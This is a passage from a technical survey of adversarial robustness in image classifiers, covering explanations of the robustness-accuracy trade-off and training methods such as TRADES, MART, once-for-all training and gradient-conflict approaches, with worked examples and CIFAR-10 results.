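Even if the robust features are good enough, a network could fail to learn them from too few training examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose points are normally distributed around opposite centres in d dimensions. At the noise level they chose, a single labelled example is enough for good clean accuracy, but robustness to ℓ∞ attacks requires many more examples. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the number required for robustness grows at least in proportion to √d.

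With one example, the learner must use it as its estimate of the centre, so its weights are very noisy. On clean inputs, the noise largely cancels out across the many coordinates. But an attacker can push every coordinate against its weight, and a weight that is mostly noise helps the attacker as much as a correct one of the same size. More examples reduce this noise.

This result explains why robustness needs more data, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* by comparing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. Both had 100% training accuracy, but clean test accuracy was 95.2% for the ordinary network and 87.3% for the robust one, so the difference lay in how well they generalised to new images. They then constructed a problem in which one classifier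 achieves both the highest possible clean accuracy and the highest possible robust accuracy. Adversarial training on a limited sample still gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. The gap disappeared when they added unlabelled examples and used a model to label them.

If the sample-size explanation is right, the accuracy gap should shrink as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite within the range they could test. With only a few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, probably because the attacked images worked as extra training data. With more images, this advantage disappeared and the robust networks eventually became less accurate than the ordinary ones. The gap might shrink again with far more data than these datasets contain, so this result neither supports nor rules out the explanation.

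In some tasks, even unlimited data leaves a gap. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied simplified transformers that learn each new task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. The classes are again normally distributed around opposite centres, but the features can have different variances. If they are uncorrelated, the best classifier under an ℓ2 attack gives feature i this weight:

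```
weight of feature i  =  mean_i / ( variance_i + τ )
```

The number τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. Take a task with two features. One has mean 1 and variance 1, and the other has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both means are one standard deviation from zero, so the features are equally predictive on clean inputs. But an attacker can reverse the small one with a much smaller change. An ℓ2 budget of 0.51 corresponds to τ = 1, and the accuracies are:

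| Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs: 1 and 10 | 92% | 1% |
| Best for attacked inputs: 0.5 and 0.1 | 85% | 69% |

The robust classifier discards most of the information in the small feature and loses 7 points of clean accuracy. More data would not recover this accuracy, because both classifiers already use the exact means and variances. Kumano proved that adversarially trained transformers with enough layers approach the best possible robust accuracy on such tasks, and that the loss in clean accuracy remains even with infinitely many training tasks and examples.

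Kumano also trained more conventional six-layer transformers to distinguish pairs of classes from real image datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. Clean accuracy on Caltech-256 varied by almost 4 points between runs, so the 3.4-point drop could be due to chance.

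The kind of training example matters as well as the number. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. Adversarial training without the 10,000 hardest images lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70% but raised accuracy under attack from 51.80% to 53.36%. Removing 10,000 easy images instead left clean accuracy almost unchanged and lowered accuracy under attack to 49.71%.

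The hard images seem to contain mostly fragile features. Ordinary training on 10,000 hard images alone gave 77.60% clean accuracy, about the same as training on 10,000 easy ones. With adversarial training, the easy images gave 61.63% clean accuracy and 39.56% under attack. The hard images gave 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% under attack, and the second figure is worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can fit hard images only by memorising them.

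They also proved, for a toy distribution, that adding hard examples always lowers robust accuracy but can raise clean accuracy. Hard examples in that distribution have no robust feature, only weak features and a "memorisation" feature that is strong during training and weak on new data. The theorem follows almost directly from this assumption, so the experiments are the stronger evidence. They suggest that collecting more images of the same mixture would help less than collecting images with clear robust features.

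### Whether the classifier is too simple

A robust classifier may need a more complicated decision boundary than an accurate one. Preetum Nakkiran made this argument in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019). He constructed a task on which every linear classifier satisfies this inequality for some constant γ above zero:

```
robust error  +  (clean error)^γ  ≥  1
```

As a linear classifier's clean error approaches zero, its robust error must approach 100%. If γ were 0.5, for example, a classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran attributed the conflict to the use of linear classifiers, not to the task itself. If the same holds for images, larger networks should lose less clean accuracy.

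*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also connects the loss of accuracy to a network's capacity. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with another one, which together produce a large error in it. If a network has to reduce the overlap to become robust, it can represent fewer features, which would lower its clean accuracy.

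Gorton and Lewis tested this with small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity with a few active features at a time. The approximations were more accurate for robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so the link to clean accuracy remains a plausible conjecture. If superposition does explain vulnerability, the perturbations in the mislabelled-dog experiment may consist of overlapping useful features rather than separate fragile ones.

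With no limit on complexity, the best robust classifier can stay close to the most accurate one. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the decision boundaries of the two for tasks with two classes. As long as the two class densities cross clearly at the boundary, the distance between the boundaries has these limits:

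```
boundary with corners:   distance  ≤  C · √ε
smooth boundary:         distance  ≤  C · ε
```

C depends on the task but not on ε. An earlier bound by two of the three authors was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), which makes it almost useless for images. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so at ε = 0.03 this factor is 0.999, barely less than its value of 1 at ε = 1.

The new bound limits the distance between the two boundaries, but the number of additional errors depends on how many inputs lie between them. C also typically grows with the number of dimensions. Morris and colleagues extended the result to finite training sets, but this requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) samples, a number with more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The theorem therefore describes what an ideal classifier could do and doesn't predict the results of training on real images.

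Morris and colleagues present the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier. The theorem is still compatible with the boundary result, which concerns a fixed task as the budget ε shrinks. On the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict also almost disappears when ε is well below η.

### Well-separated classes and imperfect training

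If images of different classes are far enough apart, a robust and perfectly accurate classifier must exist. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured these distances in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as dogs and birds. The table shows the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images from different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

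| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distance measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. All the remaining distances between images of different classes are larger than 2ε, so no permitted change can move an image even halfway to one from another class.

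The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves a dog picture by less than r, the picture is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction doesn't change. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't intrinsic to image classification.

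The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The proof requires the distance to all possible dog pictures, and a dataset contains only a few thousand of them. A new dog picture may be closer to a cat picture in the training set than to any dog picture there, even if it is far from both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets, not the underlying distributions.

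Separation in a finite sample also can't rule out a conflict like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs from their distribution typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the attacker needs a budget of only 0.06. A sample from that distribution would easily pass the separation test, although no classifier for it can be both very accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the full distribution is not separated, because its normal distributions overlap, but a test on a finite sample wouldn't reveal this.

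Their experiments give better evidence that training is at fault. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under 10-step PGD, but only 43.5% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. The network could evidently be both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, but this didn't generalize to new images.

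Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and often improves generalisation. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. This closed about half of the gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary network, which scored 96.66%, so some of the loss was clearly avoidable. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy only from 85.55% to 86.43%, still more than 7 points below the ordinary network.

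A robust classifier can also exist but be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of constructed tasks. Each input has several large features with values of +1 or −1, and an unknown rule maps their pattern to the label. Each input also has one small number whose sign gives the label. An ordinary learner can reach 100% clean accuracy by using the small number. An attacker can reverse the sign of that number but not the signs of the large features, so a classifier that used the rule would be perfectly robust. But the rule could be almost anything, so a learner can infer too little from examples about patterns it hasn't seen. Every learning algorithm therefore averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family, barely better than guessing.

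The theorem shows that even when classes are well separated, there may be no training method that can find the robust classifier. Real image classes presumably follow more regular rules, though, and people easily recognise slightly altered photographs.

### When the correct label changes inside the budget

The usual definition of robustness assumes that the label of an image stays correct for every permitted change. Pang and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022). Many images are ambiguous, and the probability of each label changes gradually from one image to the next. Suppose an image is a cat with 90% probability and a slightly altered version with 85%. A model that reports exactly these probabilities should count as perfect. The usual robust error compares its answer for the altered image with the 90% of the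 original, however, and penalises the difference:

```
usual robust error:    compare  model(x′)  with  truth(x)
SCORE:                 compare  model(x′)  with  truth(x′)
```

Here x′ is the worst permitted version of x. Training on the usual error therefore pushes a model away from the true probabilities, which Pang and colleagues consider an essential reason for the trade-off. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's prediction for the altered image with the true probabilities for that same image. A model that predicts the true probabilities then has zero error, so the definition no longer puts accuracy and robustness in conflict.

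On the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack makes the weak features of an input typical of the other class. The other class really is more likely given those features, so with this change SCORE would count the most accurate classifier's changed answer under attack as correct rather than as an error. Whether this is reasonable depends on where labels come from. If a person decides that a slightly altered dog is still a dog, the classifier has made an error, even if the weak features make another class more likely.

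*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) concludes instead that the same ambiguity in labels limits the robust accuracy that anyone could prove. If images of different classes overlap or lie within each other's perturbation budgets, no classifier can be right everywhere around them. Requiring only that predictions stay constant within the budget would avoid this limit, but a classifier that gives every image the same label would meet that requirement.

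A complete change of class within the budget is probably rare in CIFAR-10, because Yang and colleagues found that the closest images from different classes are almost seven budgets apart. Smaller changes in class probability could still affect training, so they may explain part of the accuracy gap. SCORE is also hard to apply because datasets usually give one label per image, and nobody knows the true class probabilities of the altered versions. A developer who needs a vehicle to recognise every slightly altered stop sign still has to measure robust accuracy in the usual way.

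### What is proved and what is measured

Most of the proofs concern distributions that researchers constructed, while the experiments on real images test only parts of each explanation.

| Explanation | Theorem | Measurement on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Tsipras and colleagues: a limit for every classifier on one toy distribution | Ilyas and colleagues: networks can classify CIFAR-10 images using mostly fragile features |
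| Too little data | Schmidt and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues: constructed tasks | Robust networks generalise worse to new images |
| Too simple a classifier | Nakkiran: linear classifiers on one constructed task | Only the indirect evidence from superposition |
| Imperfect training | Yang and colleagues: a robust classifier exists for any separated distribution | Finite datasets are separated, and dropout reduces the gap |
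| Hard examples | Lee and colleagues: a toy distribution with an assumed memorisation feature | Removing hard CIFAR-10 images raises robust and lowers clean accuracy |
| Definition of robustness | Pang and colleagues: true probabilities don't minimise the usual robust error | Distances between classes suggest that complete label changes are rare |

The boundary result of Morris and colleagues covers a broad class of distributions, but image datasets cannot meet its conditions on sample size. Kumano's proof that the loss of clean accuracy persists with unlimited data applies only to normally distributed classes. No one has proved that a robust network must lose some clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, or trained one that loses none. The experiments show that better training can recover part of the loss.

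## Joint training with one weighted loss

The simplest joint method minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, with weight w on the clean loss and 1 − w on the attacked loss. Goodfellow and colleagues chose w = 0.5 as an initial guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try other values. They valued the attacked term largely because it reduced overfitting. In their larger MNIST network, adding it lowered the error rate on clean digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. On harder datasets and with stronger attacks, clean accuracy usually falls instead, and the choice of weight becomes important.

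### What the weight does, and why some methods drop the clean term

At a weight of 0.5, an attacked image has more influence on training than the clean original because the network gives its correct class a lower probability. Suppose that probability is 90% for the clean image and 10% for the attacked one. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each image pushes up the correct class's score in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.1 for the clean image and 0.9 for the attacked one. The attacked image therefore pushes nine times as hard at w = 0.5. The pushes would be equal only if the clean loss had a weight of w = 0.9, and this value shifts during training as the probabilities change.

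Mądry and colleagues left out the clean term because they wanted to guarantee that no permitted change to an image would cause an error. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so the worst-case loss on an image is never lower than its clean loss. A network with a worst-case loss close to zero would therefore be accurate on clean images too, and a separate clean term would be unnecessary.

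Real networks are far from that point. Some small networks predicted the same class for every image after PGD training, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

Clean images in the training batches can also reduce robustness. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255 and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD, each attack aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class. Equal weights gave 20.9% robust accuracy. When they removed all clean images and kept the attacked ones, robust accuracy rose to 39.2%. (Attacks that accept any wrong class are harder to resist, so these figures aren't comparable with the ImageNet leaderboard.)

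Most of this difference came from batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Attacked images produce larger means and variances than clean ones, so shared statistics fit neither group well. Xie and Yuille gave each group its own normalisation layers and shared all other weights. With the layers for attacked images, the network had 38.3% robust accuracy, almost as much as a network trained only on attacked images. With the layers for clean images, it had 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly more than an ordinary network.

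These two figures don't describe one classifier that is both accurate and robust, because someone has to choose the normalisation layers before classifying an image, usually without knowing whether the image has been attacked. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) therefore uses separate layers during training and a single set afterwards.

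### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, replaced the attacked loss with a different term. Their method, TRADES, starts from the observation that robust errors come from two groups of images. The network gets some images wrong even without an attack, which is the natural error. It gets others right, but some permitted change would take them across the decision boundary, which is the boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so:

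```
robust error  =  natural error  +  boundary error
```

For a model with 85% clean accuracy and 53% robust accuracy, in percentage points:

```
robust error    =  100 − 53  =  47
natural error   =  100 − 85  =  15
boundary error  =   47 − 15  =  32
```

Out of 100 test images, this model misclassifies 15 without any attack, misclassifies another 32 only when attacked, and classifies the remaining 53 correctly under attack. About two thirds of the robust errors are therefore on images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the true boundary error may be larger than 32 points.

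The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a trade-off. To show that the two errors can conflict, Zhang and colleagues cut the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but an attacker can always reach the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. If a classifier always answers "positive", both its natural error and its robust error are 50%. The example is extreme because the correct label changes within the attacker's budget around every point.

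### The TRADES loss and one update

Training can't minimise the two errors directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. The ordinary clean loss stands in for the natural error. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues used the fact that an attack on a correctly classified image succeeds only if it changes the network's answer. A penalty on such changes doesn't need the label:

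```
loss  =  L(x, y)  +  β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  D( p(x), p(x + δ) )
```

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and D measures how much two such lists differ, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets how heavily the loss penalizes a change in the output. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a closely related expression is an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest achievable natural error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all distributions. They describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic.

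Suppose the network gives a cat picture probabilities of 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog". One update then works as follows.

1. The attack adds a tiny amount of random noise to the picture. Without the noise, both outputs would be identical, and the gradient of their difference would be zero.
2. PGD changes the picture to make the two outputs differ as much as possible within the budget. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps on CIFAR-10. Suppose the attacked picture ends at 60% "cat" and 40% "dog".
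3. The training code computes the loss:

```
clean loss     =  −ln 0.9                                    =  0.105
difference D   =  0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.6)  +  0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.4)  =  0.226

total for β = 1:   0.105 + 0.226        =  0.33
total for β = 6:   0.105 + 6 × 0.226    =  1.46
```

4. An ordinary training step changes the network's weights to reduce the average total over the batch.

The network still classifies the picture as a cat under this attack, but the penalty already applies because the network's confidence has dropped. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network more certain about the attacked picture or less certain about the clean one. A network that gave every picture the same probabilities would have no penalty. The clean loss prevents this, but its relative weight falls as β increases.

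### The published sweep over β

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested each model with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. The table shows results for eight of these values. The two error columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
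| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 10.44 | 51.85 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 12.09 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 14.78 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 16.18 | 34.15 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 17.10 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28 | 31.08 |

As β grows, the network gains less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. This gain is more than 6 points between β = 0.1 and 0.2, about one point between 2 and 3, and a third of a point between 4 and 5. On MNIST, an easier task, raising β over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

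TRADES also did better than the plain weighted loss in the same paper. On WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, a Kurakin-style mixture of clean and attacked losses gave 85.25% clean accuracy and 45.89% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. TRADES with β = 1 was better on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%. With β = 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. These were leading results in 2019, but the current CIFAR-10 leaders are well ahead on both.

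### MART and misclassified images

The TRADES penalty favours consistent predictions even on images that the network misclassifies. If the network labels a clean image of a dog as "cat", the penalty pushes it to keep predicting "cat" under attack, and only the clean term pushes it towards "dog".

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much misclassified training images affect robustness. They adversarially trained a small network, which still misclassified 13% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, then retrained it without attacking those images. Robust accuracy dropped sharply, but it dropped only slightly when they instead left an equal number of correctly classified images unattacked. Adding a TRADES-style penalty to the loss on attacked images also helped more for the misclassified group than for the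 correctly classified one.

Their method, MART, therefore gives the penalty a different weight for each image:

```
loss  =  BCE( p(x_adv), y )  +  λ · D( p(x), p(x_adv) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) )
```

Here x_adv is the attacked copy of the image x, and the last factor is the total probability the network assigns to wrong classes on the clean image. With λ = 5, the penalty in the second term has a weight of 0.5 if the correct class has a probability of 90%, and 4 if it has a probability of 20%. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual loss on the attacked image plus an extra penalty on the most probable wrong class. Unlike TRADES, MART has no separate loss for mistakes on clean images. The clean image affects only the second term, so MART lies between adversarial-only and joint training.

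The table gives the CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD at 8/255. For the larger network, the robust accuracy comes from the checkpoint where it was highest.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial-only | 84.44% | 47.55% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 83.07% | 55.57% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial-only | 87.30% | 52.68% |
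| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | MART | 84.17% | 58.56% |

MART was more robust than TRADES at about the same clean accuracy, but its lead shrank from 5.3 points on the small network to 2.2 on the large one. The small-network comparison may be uneven. Both of its TRADES figures match the β = 4 row of Zhang and colleagues' sweep to the second decimal, so they may come from that paper rather than from a new run with the same settings. MART still had lower clean accuracy than adversarial-only training, by 1.4 points on the small network and 3.1 on the large one.

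### Choosing the balance after training

With either loss, a developer who wants a different balance has to train another network. Once-for-all adversarial training (OAT) avoids this by making the weight an input to the network. In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) drew a weight w for each training image at random from 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0. The code used this weight in the loss and also passed it to the network, where small added layers turned it into a scale and a shift for the internal activations. After training, the user can change the balance at any time by changing the weight.

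The first version failed because of batch normalisation. On SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, robust accuracy stayed at about 62% for every weight from 0 to 0.9, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. Wang, Chen and colleagues then added separate normalisation layers for w = 1 and for all other weights. A single network could now move between these two settings:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-7) |
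|---|---|---|
| Most robust | 94.43% | 62.16% |
| Most accurate | 97.07% | 37.32% |

The results were close to those of networks trained separately for each weight, and sometimes better. OAT also worked for weights not used in training, such as 0.75. The added layers increased the computation per image by only about 1.7% in a ResNet-34. Seven-step PGD is a weak test, but the pattern was similar with 20 steps.

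OAT reduces the computation needed to choose a point on the trade-off but doesn't remove the trade-off. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could switch to a more robust setting in an adverse environment. The vehicle would need to recognise that environment, and it would be less accurate on ordinary images while using that setting.

### What a fixed weight can miss

Even a developer who tries every possible weight may not find every useful model. Suppose training could produce three models with these losses:

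| Model | Clean loss | Attacked loss | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

All three lie on the Pareto front, since none of them is better than another on both losses. But for every w, either A or C has a lower weighted loss than B, so minimising it never selects B. A developer who needs both losses below 0.7 would have to use B.

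*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes this limit for training on several tasks at once, where a weighted sum reaches the convex parts of the front but misses the concave parts, as at B. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) worked out exactly when a weighted sum can reach the whole front of a linear model and concluded that in general it can't. Neither paper studied adversarial training. Nobody has mapped the full front for a large robust network, and the TRADES sweep has no obvious gap, so it's unclear how often this limit matters in practice. Another approach is to change how the two gradients combine at each update, which also addresses conflicts between them.

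A more practical problem is that a weight sets the relative importance of the two losses, while a developer often has a minimum accuracy in mind. If the requirement is 84% clean accuracy, then in the results of Zhang and colleagues, β = 6 meets it on WideResNet-34-10, but even β = 3 misses it on ResNet-18. The right weight depends on the network, the data and the attack, so the developer has to train several models and check each one.

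The total loss also doesn't show whether the target has been met. With w = 0.5, a total of 0.5 could mean a clean loss of 0.2 and an attacked loss of 0.8, or the reverse. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, methods with a fixed penalty typically can't guarantee either clean or robust performance beyond the training samples.

*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) makes the clean requirement part of the problem:

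```
minimise  attacked loss     subject to     clean loss  ≤  ρ
```

The developer chooses the limit ρ on the clean loss, and training adjusts that loss's weight ν. The weight starts at zero, rises while the clean loss is above ρ and falls while it is below. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the trained network approximately meets the limit on new data with high probability. A fixed weight has no such guarantee, even though the two formulas look almost the same. But the limit applies to the average loss rather than to accuracy, and no value of ν helps if the network can't reach ρ.

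### The losses as baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use all of these losses, now mostly as starting points or baselines. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* uses the plain mixture. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls PGD training, TRADES and MART "solid benchmarks" and compares its own method with four common baselines and 14 newer ones.

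Much of the newer work treats images individually instead of searching for one better weight, but researchers disagree about whether to give more weight to images near the decision boundary or attack them less. Wang, Ye and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly but got wrong under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images barely changed robust accuracy and could raise clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other correctly classified images made the network much less robust. This doesn't contradict MART's finding, because MART's experiment concerned images that the network got wrong without an attack.

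A baseline called TRADES can also be weaker than the original. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) used TRADES with image classifiers trained in the usual way and with others trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct guesses. Under one of the improved PGD attacks from AutoAttack, they report 24.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the usual training and 36.27% for reinforcement learning. But they generated the training attacks with single-step FGSM, whereas Zhang and colleagues used ten PGD steps and reached about 50% under 20-step PGD with ResNet-18. Differences in networks and test attacks may explain part of that gap, but beating the weaker version doesn't show that a method beats TRADES as published.

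## Handling conflict between the two objectives during joint training

A weighted loss adds up the gradients of its two terms at every update. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, a step can lower the total loss while raising one of the two. Take a network with only two weights and these gradients:

```
clean gradient      (  1.0,  0.0 )
robust gradient     ( −1.8,  2.4 )
sum                 ( −0.8,  2.4 )
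```

Training moves the weights against the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sum moves them by (+0.008, −0.024). Each loss changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient and this movement:

```
clean loss        1.0 × 0.008                       =  +0.008
attacked loss    −1.8 × 0.008  +  2.4 × (−0.024)    =  −0.072
```

The combined loss falls by 0.064, but the clean loss rises. Gradient surgery, a technique from multi-task learning, removes the part of the robust gradient that points against the clean one, which here is the −1.8. Adding the clean gradient to what remains gives (1, 2.4), and a descent step using this gradient lowers both losses. The attacked loss falls by only 0.040 instead of 0.072, so protecting the clean loss slows robust training.

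### Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, use a rule that can favour the clean loss more strongly than this. It depends on φ, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. The developer chooses a target γ for the cosine, for example 0.8:

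```
if φ > γ:    update  =  g_clean
if φ ≤ γ:    update  =  g_robust  +  k · g_clean

k  =  ‖g_robust‖ · ( γ·√(1 − φ²) − φ·√(1 − γ²) )  /  ( ‖g_clean‖ · √(1 − γ²) )
```

The factor k adds just enough of the clean gradient to bring the cosine between the update and the clean gradient up to γ. In the two-weight example, φ is −1.8/3 = −0.6. With γ = 0.8, k is 5 and the update is (3.2, 2.4). The table compares the effects of one step at the same learning rate.

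| Update | Change in clean loss | Change in attacked loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum: (−0.8, 2.4) | +0.008 | −0.072 |
| Conflicting part removed: (1, 2.4) | −0.010 | −0.040 |
| Conflict-aware, γ = 0.8: (3.2, 2.4) | −0.032 | 0.000 |
| Conflict-aware, γ = 0.9: (4.96, 2.4) | −0.050 | +0.032 |

In this example, the attacked loss stops falling at γ = 0.8 and rises at γ = 0.9. The rule can therefore reverse the conflict instead of removing it, raising the attacked loss while lowering the clean loss. This fits the rule's purpose, since Xue and colleagues prioritize clean accuracy.

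They measure conflict with a single number:

```
μ  =  ‖g_clean‖ · ‖g_robust‖ · ( 1 − φ )
```

The example has μ = 1 × 3 × 1.6 = 4.8. A low μ can mean either that the gradients agree or that one of them has become very small. Xue and colleagues used an approximation for small perturbations to prove an upper limit on μ that grows with the square of the attack budget. In a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 2s, the measured μ also grew almost quadratically with the budget.

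On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and γ = 0.8, the method reached 86.59% clean accuracy and 74.42% accuracy under PGD, compared with 82.39% and 47.03% for an equally weighted loss. But the same network reached only 35.17% under AutoAttack. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Robust Alignment, ordinary PGD training of a ResNet-18 gave 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack. Raising γ to 0.9 increased the method's clean accuracy to 90.09% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy to 24.72%. This looks like a move along the usual trade-off towards clean accuracy.

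The high PGD accuracy probably comes from gradient masking. The network still classified 70.33% of the images correctly under PGD at 32/255, four times the perturbation budget used in training, although so much larger a budget should have lowered accuracy far more. Xue and colleagues tried to rule out masking with the gradient-free Square Attack. That attack was too weak to do so, because a network with no adversarial training kept 70.3% accuracy under it, more than the 68.1% of the network with equally weighted losses.

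### Subtracting the clean gradient

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) appears to propose the opposite remedy. It combines three gradients: one from clean images, one from attacked images, and one from attacked images after a small harmful change to the network's weights. The third comes from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an existing method that makes robust training less sensitive to small weight changes.

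ExGrad sets the three coefficients for each batch by measuring how each gradient affects the attacked images' margins. An image's margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means an error.

1. PGD attacks the images, and AWP finds the harmful change to the weights. The code computes the three gradients and then restores the original weights.
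2. From these weights, the code takes a small trial step along each gradient, records how every attacked image's margin changes and undoes the step.
3. A small optimisation problem finds the coefficients with the best predicted margins, giving more weight to images with small or negative ones. The coefficients must add up to 1, and the sum of their squares may not exceed R². They may be negative.
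4. The network takes one real step along the combined gradient.

With R = 0.8, the coefficient of the clean gradient was negative for 58.4% of batches in the first epoch, and the share quickly approached 100%. With R = 1, the average coefficients at the most robust checkpoints were −0.326 for the clean gradient, 0.601 for the attacked one and 0.725 for the AWP one.

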